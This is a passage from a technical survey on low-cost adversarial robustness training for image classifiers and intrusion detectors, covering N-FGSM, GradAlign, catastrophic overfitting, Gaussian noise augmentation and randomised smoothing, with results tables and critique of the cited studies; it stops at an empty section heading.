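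Hakim's group used HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that needs only the model's answers, so they could run the same attack on the tree and the networks:

| Detector | Accuracy lost under attack |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, convolutional network | 0.44 to 0.45 |
| Fully connected network, LSTM | 0.88 |

All four models started with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95. The tree and the convolutional network kept about half of that, while the other two fell to 0.06. The difference between architectures is large, but it doesn't separate trees from neural networks.

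The tree may also be less robust than it looks. HopSkipJump must start from an input that the model misclassifies, and it fails if it can't find one. If the tree gave the same answer to almost every random starting point, the attack would fail on all the records of that class. Accuracy would then stay near 50%, as observed, because half of the records were malicious and half benign. Hakim and colleagues did not check for this, and they tested only 100 records, once. Many of the altered records also could not exist, because all 16 input features are yes-or-no indicators and HopSkipJump changes values continuously.

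The detectors had a bigger problem with unfamiliar networks. Their F1 score, which both missed attacks and false alarms lower, was about 0.97 on the network where they trained. It fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third, even though no attacker had altered the records. Hakim and colleagues traced much of this drop to port categories. The tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of malicious records on the first network but in less than 0.5% on the other two. A2PM would probably not solve this problem, because it doesn't change the port, so its copies would have missing ports just as often as the original records.

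## Random noise with one gradient step, and other cheap attacks

Random perturbation makes sense for training decision trees, which have no input gradient. For a neural network, computing the input gradient once takes only about two thirds of the computation of an ordinary training step, so noise training's main competitors at low computation are methods that use a little attack information. Some compute one gradient per image or reuse a gradient from the previous step, while others prepare the perturbations before training or use the forward pass to find the directions to which the network is sensitive.

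### Free and one-step adversarial training

An ordinary backward pass carries derivatives from the loss back to the first layer, so extending it to the input to get an attack gradient takes little extra computation. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi's group proposed in 2019, trains on the same batch several times in a row. Each time, it uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation for the next repetition.

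Each step of free training takes one pass, as in ordinary training, but the method needs more steps. *Make Some Noise* ran free training for 96 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the other methods for 30. Free training therefore took 1.6 times as many passes in total as one-step training, which takes two passes per step.

*Fast is better than free* trains on one-step (FGSM) attacks. Each attack starts at a random point within the perturbation budget, takes a step of 1.25 times the budget, and is clipped back to the budget. The random start was meant to prevent a sudden failure that had made one-step training unusable, but it works only at small and medium budgets.

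### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within an epoch, while remaining robust to FGSM. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give an example at a budget of 16/255 in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 74.42% of clean images, 87.82% of images attacked with FGSM, and none of those attacked with multi-step PGD. The FGSM perturbations raised accuracy above its level on clean images, so they no longer worked as attacks.

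The collapse happens when the loss curves too sharply for one gradient to describe it. FGSM then steps past the harmful perturbations to a point where the loss is low, and the network trains on images that are no longer hard to classify. According to Lin, training on perturbed images that fail to mislead the network distorts the decision boundary, which produces more such images. Suppressing these images prevents the collapse. A second explanation is that the network learns shortcuts that defeat the training attack without making the network robust. Perturbing the weights during training disrupts these shortcuts.

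*Make Some Noise* also found that input gradients grow by several orders of magnitude after the collapse. A developer can easily detect the collapse by running a short PGD attack on a few batches after each epoch, but only after the model has lost its robustness.

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, prevents the collapse by keeping the loss close to linear. It adds a penalty to FGSM training that compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

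$$\lambda\left(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\right)$$

If the loss is linear around the image, the two gradients point the same way and the penalty is zero. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient with respect to the weights, so training takes three to four times as long as plain one-step training. The penalty strength $\lambda$ also needs tuning, and the recommended value is 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255.

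### N-FGSM

N-FGSM, the method that *Make Some Noise* introduced, replaces the penalty with random noise. For each batch, the program takes these steps:

1. Add uniform noise of up to twice the budget to every pixel.
2. Compute the attack gradient at the noisy image.
3. Move every pixel by the full budget along the sign of that gradient.
4. Train on the result without clipping it back towards the clean image.

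In symbols, the training image is

$$x' = x + \eta + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-2\epsilon,\, 2\epsilon)$$

At a budget of 8/255, a pixel can therefore change by up to 24/255. Clipping each pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its clean value would cancel half of the gradient step on average, because noise of this size would already put many pixels at the edge of the allowed range. In the experiments, clipping reduced robustness substantially, and more so with stronger noise.

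The next table gives the percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 of a PreActResNet-18 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Each figure is the average of three runs, and the training and test budgets are the same.

| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 66.12 | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free | 62.47 | 46.03 | 39.87 | 22.99 | 0.00 |
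| GradAlign | 67.13 | 48.14 | 40.75 | 34.51 | 26.64 |
| N-FGSM | 67.09 | 48.12 | 41.56 | 36.43 | 27.67 |
| PGD-2 | 67.62 | 49.58 | 43.30 | 38.13 | 9.60 |
| PGD-10 | 68.29 | 51.33 | 45.02 | 39.93 | 32.22 |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign at small budgets and is slightly better at large ones. It is about three points behind PGD-10 training at 8/255 and more than four behind at 16/255. At 4/255, plain FGSM does as well as N-FGSM, so the noise matters only where one-step training would otherwise collapse. The average for free training at 12/255 may hide such a collapse, because its standard deviation of 16.26 points is consistent with two runs at about 34% accuracy and one at zero.

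The networks remain robust under AutoAttack, though their scores are lower. At 8/255, N-FGSM scored 44.36% and GradAlign 44.11%, about the same as the PGD-trained model of Mądry's group, which has a different architecture. At 16/255, N-FGSM fell from 27.67% under PGD to 19.00% under AutoAttack, so PGD overstates the robustness of these networks more at larger budgets.

On ImageNet the gain is much smaller. At 6/255, N-FGSM scored 17.12%, FGSM with a random start 16.49% and plain FGSM 0.08%. At 2/255, plain FGSM was slightly ahead of N-FGSM, at 38.21% to 38.07%. The ImageNet runs also used a different noise setting and, at the two larger budgets, a modified learning-rate schedule that helped N-FGSM but not the other two methods.

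The default settings don't prevent the collapse in every case. On SVHN at 12/255, the PreActResNet-18 needed noise of three times the budget. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, needed noise of four times the budget on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a smaller gradient step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. It is therefore still worth checking for a collapse with PGD.

### Separating the noise from the gradient

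N-FGSM's robustness could come from the noise, the gradient or the larger total perturbation. *Make Some Noise* varied the first two separately, which also tests the third. The test budget was 8/255, and the table gives percent accuracy under the same PGD attack.

| Largest noise | Gradient step 6/255 | Gradient step 8/255 | Gradient step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 44.14 | 47.93 | 0.00 |
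| 8/255 | 44.44 | 48.16 | 49.68 |
| 16/255 | 44.44 | 48.12 | 49.77 |

When training did not collapse, quadrupling the noise changed robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Raising the gradient step from 6/255 to 10/255 added more than five points, but with the strongest noise it also lowered clean accuracy from 84.49% to 76.49%. Lengthening the step without adding noise gave zero robust accuracy, so a larger perturbation is not enough on its own. The robustness therefore comes from the gradient, and the noise allows a large enough step without a collapse.

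In these experiments, noise alone helped only against small perturbations, and it helped much less as the budget grew. This agrees with Robey's result for uniform noise at 8/255. It also fits the linear example, where the gradient step would do nearly all the damage even though noise accounts for more than half of the squared length of N-FGSM's average perturbation.

Niu and colleagues arrived at almost the same method by simplifying GradAlign. They first replaced its gradient comparison with a comparison of the network's outputs, which halved the training time. They then dropped the comparison and trained only on FGSM examples computed from noisy images. Their version, NoiseAug, uses noise of up to three times the budget and clips the gradient step to the budget. At 8/255 it scored 48.16% under PGD and 44.48% under AutoAttack, nearly the same as N-FGSM. Because two groups got similar results,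 the evidence for this method is stronger than for most methods in the field.

The variance of the noise matters much more than its type. *Make Some Noise* found almost the same accuracy with Gaussian and uniform noise of equal standard deviation. At a budget of 16/255, Niu and colleagues got 16.36% accuracy with uniform noise bounded by the budget. The standard deviation across their five runs was 13.39 points, which suggests that two runs collapsed. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the budget, and so three times the variance, gave a stable 28.74%.

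Other random changes to the images did not prevent the collapse. Niu and colleagues tried adding Cutout, which blanks out a random square, Mixup or CutMix to FGSM training at 16/255. Accuracy under PGD stayed at 0.00% with each of the three, while noise raised it to 29.40%. So more varied training data does not explain why noise helps. The group also found that noise improved the agreement between gradients at clean and noisy images, while the other three did not.

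Pixel noise in particular would help because training on noise penalizes the curvature of the loss, which is what makes one-step attacks fail. This penalty grows with the variance of the noise. The gradient step adds a penalty on the slope, which noise training lacks. This account is an approximation for small perturbations, but it explains why the variance matters and why noise alone gives weak results.

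N-FGSM's results also count against an earlier explanation of why the random start helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that it helps mainly by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation valid. But N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's.

Noise does not prevent ordinary robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack rises on the training images and falls on the test images. In a long training run, N-FGSM's test accuracy under attack peaked at 48.48% and ended at 36.56%. A short run avoids this and saves computation. Adding a loss term may help more than training longer. With the GAT term, N-FGSM reached 51.80% at 8/255, slightly above the 51.33% of PGD-10 training, though only under PGD attacks.

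### Perturbations from a generator trained in advance

The Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA) moves all computation of attack gradients out of the model's training. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a separate network, the generator, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation of at most 0.03 per pixel, or about 8/255. The generator learns to raise the loss of a classifier. It trains for ten epochs, and the classifier gets new random weights at the start of each epoch, which then stay frozen. This keeps the generator from specialising in one model, but it also means that the generator never trains against a trained classifier.

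The developer then freezes the generator and applies it to the images while training the real model. This takes one forward pass through the generator and no attack gradient. The generator is deterministic, so without other augmentation, UAA is equivalent to making one fixed perturbed copy of each image, except that the perturbation is learned instead of random.

Wang and colleagues tested UAA with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Their main result is 48.83% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, with 92.29% on clean images, but that network was also trained with AugMix and RandomErasing, which blanks out random rectangles. On CIFAR-10, UAA alone gave 25.06%, the other two augmentations without UAA gave 33.58%, and all three together gave either 48.83% or 51.17% (the paper's tables disagree). UAA seems to add some robustness, but it supplies only part of the total.

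Softened labels probably also contribute to the accuracy under FGSM. With RandAugment, a set of random image transformations, softening the labels raised that accuracy from 6.37% to 43.48%. Wang's group interpret this as a real gain from a smoother decision boundary, but the retest of logit squeezing makes gradient masking at least as likely an explanation.

The attacks also look unreliable. The PGD-trained network in the comparison scored 68.00% under PGD but only 48.95% under FGSM, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. Wang and colleagues attribute the high PGD score to training on the same attack, but this doesn't explain why FGSM lowered accuracy more. UAA shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, with 30.46% under PGD and 19.50% under FGSM. An undefended ResNet-18 scored 20.93% under PGD on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary network in Niu's tests scored 0%. The paper gives no test budget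 or AutoAttack results, so its robust accuracies can't be compared with those of N-FGSM.

### Sensitive directions without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid input gradients at every stage. They read the network's sensitive directions from its forward pass. Their method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear except where an activation replaces a negative value with zero. For a vector $z$ of hidden values, one can write this replacement as

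$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - v v^{\top})\, z$$

where $v$ is a unit vector parallel to $z - |z|$. The name comes from the Householder reflection $I - 2vv^{\top}$, which turns $z$ into its absolute value. With this substitution in every layer, the network for a given input becomes one fixed linear map plus a correction that involves only a few directions, at most one per activation layer.

During training, the program computes what the activation changed at each layer $\ell$ and passes this change through the remaining layers with their activations removed:

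$$\phi_\ell = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_{\ell+1}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell) - z_\ell\big)$$

Here each $A$ is a layer without its activation. The program multiplies $\phi_\ell$ by a random number between $-1$ and $1$, adds the result to the network's logits, and penalises any change in the output probabilities.

Suppose a hidden layer has the values $(2, -1)$. ReLU turns them into $(2, 0)$, a change of $(0, 1)$. Suppose also that the last layer computes the first logit with weights $(1, 3)$ and the second with weights $(2, -1)$. The clean logits are then 2 and 4, and applying the same weights to the change gives $\phi = (3, -1)$. Adding $\phi$ to the clean logits gives 5 and 3, so the predicted class changes from the second to the first. The penalty is then large, and training pushes the weights to make $\phi$ smaller.

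The directions do contain information about attacks. AutoAttack fooled an undefended convolutional network on 28.01% of MNIST images. When Johnson and Rim removed the seven corresponding input directions (out of 784 dimensions) from the perturbations, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

They then trained networks with the penalty and compared them with PGD training. Their budget is a fraction of the Euclidean length of the image, so 0.1 allows a change one tenth as long as the image itself. Accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, was:

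| Budget | Undefended | Householder | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.17 | 99.16 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD-40 training up to a budget of 0.012. This is a weak result, because the undefended network already scores 99.10% at that budget and the method classifies only about ten more test images correctly. The results at larger budgets are more informative. From 0.075 to 0.150, the method gives roughly three quarters of the improvement of PGD-40 training, which is a lot for a method that never computes an attack.

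However, it saves little computation over PGD-3 training, which is clearly more robust at the larger budgets. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with about 13.4 for PGD-3 and 110.5 for PGD-40. The extra time over ordinary training equals about 2.8 PGD steps. One-step training takes 7.8 seconds per epoch, but Johnson and Rim did not report its accuracy. They also chose their network from 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy, and the time per epoch does not include this selection.

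The method has been shown to work only on MNIST. Under a per-pixel budget of 0.1, it scored 70.05%, compared with 88.67% for PGD-40 training. None of the networks was trained for the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Attacks transferred from a second network with the same training did less damage than direct attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

### Computation and accuracy compared

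The next table combines the compute requirements and results. Unmarked rows come from tests by Niu and colleagues with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Rows marked with an asterisk use a different network, dataset or attack, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Training | Passes per step | Reported time (ordinary training = 1) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
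| FGSM with random start | 2 | about 2 | 45.34 | 42.86 |
| FGSM with noise (NoiseAug) | 2 | about 2 | 48.16 | 44.48 |
| GradAlign | about 6 | about 8 | 47.14 | 43.76 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | about 11 | 50.62 | 47.26 |
| Free* | 1, over more epochs | about 2.1 | 44.15 | 41.02 |
| UAA, RandomErasing and AugMix* | 1, plus the generator | 65% of the time for PGD training | 48.83 | – |
| Householder* | 1, with a longer forward half | 2.4 per epoch | – | 88.47 |

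The free-training row is for a WideResNet-28-10, from another group's experiments. On that network, NoiseAug scored 49.64% under PGD and 47.24% under AutoAttack in about the same time, while FGSM with a random start collapsed to zero, although it had worked on the smaller network. The UAA row is for a WideResNet-34-10 with an unstated test budget, and the Householder row is for MNIST at a relative budget of 0.1.

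Only the UAA and Householder times were clearly measured. Niu's round figures for FGSM and PGD-10 equal the pass counts and may simply be those counts. *Make Some Noise* claims a threefold speed-up over GradAlign, which it calculated rather than measured, using a count of two passes for N-FGSM and the slowdown that GradAlign's developers reported. Niu's figures imply a fourfold speed-up, so the claim is probably about right.

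The same paper's estimate that PGD-10 training takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM is too high, because it covers only the attack steps. With weight updates included, the ratio is 5.5 in forward-backward passes, or 4.6 in units of one forward pass (23 against 5).

Even so, one gradient step with noise is hard to beat on training time. PGD training of Wang's WideResNet took 10 hours and 43 minutes on one GPU. N-FGSM uses 2 passes instead of 11, so it would need about two hours for the same number of epochs. UAA with RandAugment also took two hours and scored 33.61% under an attack that was probably too weak.

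## Sensor noise, image corruptions and certified robustness

Training on perturbations from one gradient step works better than training on random noise when an attacker chooses the test perturbation. But sensor noise in dim light, failed pixels, compression artefacts, fog and snow also degrade images without an attacker. Random noise is well suited to training for sensor noise at least, because it minimises the average loss under random noise, which is what the developer wants to reduce.

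Noise training is also part of randomised smoothing, a defence against attackers that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing also requires a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, which has to run every time someone uses the network.

### Gaussian noise on damaged images

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) made noise training much more effective against corruptions such as blur, fog and compression by tuning the strength of the noise. Several earlier studies had found that noise training helped little against these corruptions, which don't look like random pixel noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. The best standard deviation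 was 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about 16 times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

They tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Three of the 15 are kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise, so the last column of the table leaves those out. Accuracies are in percent:

| Training | Clean | All 15 kinds | 12 kinds other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
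| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |

The last two columns together imply that Gaussian training raised accuracy on the three kinds of noise from about 27% to about 59%. That gain is partly due to the training noise resembling the test noise. The gain of 4.8 points on the other 12 kinds of corruption is real transfer, and it came with almost no loss of clean accuracy. AugMix, which distorts images at random in other ways, transferred even better.

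The learned noise comes from a small network, the generator, that turns random numbers into noise. It trains to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier trains to lower it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_\phi} \left[ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the generator's noise distribution, and every draw has the same Euclidean length. The generator doesn't take the image as input and draws each pixel's noise independently, so it can learn the worst distribution of this kind but can't tailor the noise to a particular image. The median length needed to cause an error in an ordinary network was 16.2 for the generator's noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise. An adversarial attack of length 0.12 reduced the same kind of network to 41.1% accuracy, so even the worst independent noise has to be over a hundred times as long.

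Training on learned noise raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.7 points over Gaussian noise across all 15 corruption types, but by only 0.6 points on the 12 that aren't noise. It also takes more work, because the generator needs gradients backpropagated through the classifier, and training has to keep mixing in noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to it. Without that mixing, ImageNet-C accuracy was 48.9%, slightly below the result with Gaussian noise.

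Rusak and colleagues also attacked these networks. With a per-pixel budget of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step, accuracy was 18.1% after ordinary training, 28.1% after Gaussian training and 58.5% for an adversarially trained network. Gaussian training gave some protection against a very weak attacker, but far less than adversarial training.

### Adversarial training with a small budget

Adversarial training looked harmful on corrupted images. Rusak's group tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that scored 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary network, and a larger pair of networks showed the same gap. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion objected in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) that such comparisons used published networks whose perturbation budgets suited adversarial attacks and had not been tuned for corruptions.

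Adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images when the perturbation budget is small. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 scored about 74.5% after ordinary training, 73.8% after adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, and 82.7% with a budget of 1/255. A large budget reduces clean accuracy so much that accuracy on corrupted images falls too.

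The next table gives the best setting of each method, in percent. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel budget | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
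| Adversarial, Euclidean budget | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |

Kireev's group concluded that adversarial training does better than simple Gaussian augmentation, and this holds when every training image is noisy. But when noise was added to only half the images, as Rusak's group had recommended, Gaussian augmentation did better by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 6.8 points on ImageNet-100-C.

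Kireev and colleagues show these Gaussian scores only for illustration, because the test contains Gaussian noise. They add that removing Gaussian noise from the test would not be enough, since training on it also helps with the other kinds of noise. The results by type of damage support this objection. On CIFAR-10-C, training with noise on all images greatly improved accuracy on noise but lowered it on weather and digital damage, while adversarial training improved average accuracy for every type. But Rusak's results without the noise categories show that the benefits of half-noise training can transfer to other damage, at least on ImageNet. Kireev and colleagues did not report half-noise results without the noise categories in their main comparison, so it remains unclear whether half-noise training or small-budget adversarial training works better.

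Adversarial training takes fairly little compute here. At such small perturbation budgets, one gradient step works as well as PGD, and training on CIFAR-10 took 1.3 hours compared with 0.8 for ordinary training. A developer who expects sensor noise has little reason to spend even that extra time. One who can't predict the type of corruption could use AugMix, which scored higher than adversarial training on both datasets without computing any attacks.

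### Overfitting to one noise level

Adding noise to all training images rather than half of them makes a surprisingly large difference. Kireev et al. attribute this to what they call σ-overfitting, in which a network adapts to the one noise strength it trained on and performs worse on images with weaker noise or none.

When $d$ is large, a Gaussian noise vector with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\sigma = 0.05$, this length is about 2.77, with a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{2} = 0.035$, so practically all the noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the clean image. Training on them lowers the loss on that shell, but nothing in the objective controls the loss inside it. Adversarial training searches for the worst point in a whole ball, including the interior.

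Kireev's group measured the average loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The network trained only on noise of 0.05 had its lowest loss just below 0.05 and did worse on both cleaner and noisier images. Leaving half of each training batch clean mostly fixed this. It raised accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.7 points on clean images, and the best noise level for training rose from 0.05 to 0.1. Adversarial training did not benefit from the same change. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.4% when half of each batch was clean and 82.7% when none was.

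The problem is worse on larger images, where the shell is thinner relative to its radius. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues tried ten noise strengths from 0.001 to 0.6, adding noise to every image. The weakest did best, but it still scored below ordinary training on corrupted images. Half-noise training didn't fully solve the problem either. When a network was trained with noise of 0.5, its loss peaked at a noise level of about 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at 0.45.

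The same weakness may be visible in the results of Rusak et al., who lengthened a random perturbation until the network made its first error. For the network trained on noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the median length was 74.8, which on a 224 × 224 colour image corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. That is well below the training noise and about where Kireev's network had its peak. In Rusak's experiments, training on five strengths, which seems an obvious remedy, did slightly worse than training on 0.5 alone.

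### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns accuracy in noise into a guarantee against attack. Let $f$ be a trained network that outputs a class. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose that $f$ chooses the most common class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

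$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of $g$. As before, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and the network gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, then $p_A = 0.99$, $p_B$ is at most 0.01, and $R = 0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$.

The proof asks how badly a shift of the image could hurt the vote. When an attacker adds $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with the image, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$. Of all the classifiers that give the right answer with probability $p_A$ around $x$, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share of correct votes after the shift is

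$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a shift of 0.25 lowers the share from 99% to about 91%, and a shift of 0.58 lowers it to one half, where the guarantee ends. The result holds for any network and is tight, since for any perturbation longer than $R$ there is some classifier with the same probabilities whose vote would change.

With two classes, the formula for the certified radius is the same one that relates a linear classifier's error rate in noise to the distance to its nearest error. No adversarial perturbation smaller than this radius can change the smoothed classifier's vote, but the radius guarantees nothing about an unsmoothed network.

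The guarantee therefore applies only to $g$. In the worked example, $f$ misclassifies up to one noisy copy in a hundred, and an attacker who could submit an image directly to it might find an error well within the certified radius of 0.58. A developer who trains on Gaussian noise but leaves out the vote has no certificate.

Training on noise matters because it raises $p_A$. A network trained without heavy noise often misclassifies heavily noisy images, which makes the radius small or zero. Cohen's group therefore trained on Gaussian noise of the same strength as the vote uses. σ-overfitting does little harm here because the finished system only runs the network at that noise level.

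Cohen's group obtained the following results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the value in the third column.

| σ | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Radius | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

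More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unattacked images. The radii are also small in per-pixel terms. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each, or all the values in a 224 × 224 image by about two thirds of a step each. Gaussian smoothing certifies only a ball in Euclidean distance, although *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that extends smoothing to regions of other shapes.

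### The cost at test time

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen et al. used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card.

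Prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the program returned no prediction for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker can push the vote towards a tie so that the program returns no prediction, even when the perturbation is shorter than the certified radius.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the largest radius that the program can certify with an error probability of $\alpha$ is

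$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the largest $\ell_2$ radius that randomized smoothing can certify is 0.95 with 100,000 noisy copies of the input, 0.38 with 100, and 0.32 with 64, the number used in the 2026 benchmark of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks.

Smoothing moves computation from training to prediction. Training on fresh noise takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per image per epoch, compared with 23 for PGD-10 training. Over 40 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this saves the equivalent of 40 million forward passes. But each prediction with 100 noisy copies takes 99 more passes than a single-pass prediction, so the saving is gone after about 400,000 predictions, which a busy service could make in a day.

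### Adversarial training for the vote

Noise training makes the network accurate on an average noisy copy, and one can do better by training against attacks on the vote itself. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, did this in three steps for each image:

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors and average the network's class probabilities over the noisy copies.
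2. Run PGD, or a similar attack, to lower the average probability of the correct class.
3. Add the same $m$ noise vectors to the resulting adversarial example and train on these copies.

The order of the first two steps matters because averaging the probabilities before taking the loss attacks the smoothed classifier directly. An attack that averages the losses of the copies instead searches for an image that the network reliably misclassifies in noise, and Cohen's group had found such attacks ineffective. Salman's group also found that ordinary adversarial training of the network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than their method.

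On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were larger:

| Radius | Noise training (%) | Adversarial training for the vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 |

Achieving these gains cancels the saving in training computation. With ten attack steps and eight noise vectors, for example, each image takes 184 units per epoch, eight times as much as PGD-10 training, and the vote still has to run at test time. Salman and colleagues trained with one to eight noise vectors, so the extra computation can be much smaller.

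The row for 1.75 is roughly comparable to the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel, because any change within that budget has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. Noise training with a vote therefore guarantees at least 10% accuracy at that budget, and adding adversarial training raises the guarantee to 24%. The PGD-trained model from Mądry's group scored 44% under AutoAttack, but that is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while the certified accuracies are lower bounds. The certified accuracies date from 2019, and later methods may have raised them.

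## Training on devices with little computing power

Random-perturbation training saves computation only while a network trains. The finished network has the same layers and runs at the same speed whether its developer trained it on clean images, noise or attacks. (Randomised smoothing is an exception, because it runs the network many times for each prediction and takes a vote.) Developers can therefore train on a powerful machine and copy the weights to a small device. In *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), for example, all the adversarial training of object detectors took place on a workstation with eight high-end graphics cards, separate from the small device. *David and Goliath* (2024) recommends training-based defences for microcontrollers because they add no computation when the network runs.

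The saving in computation matters when a device has to train the model itself. In on-device adaptation, a device adjusts its model to local data, such as a camera adapting to the lighting in one building. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send only weight changes to a server, which combines them. Both methods keep the data on the device, often for privacy, so a larger machine can't take over the training.

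### A ten-minute epoch

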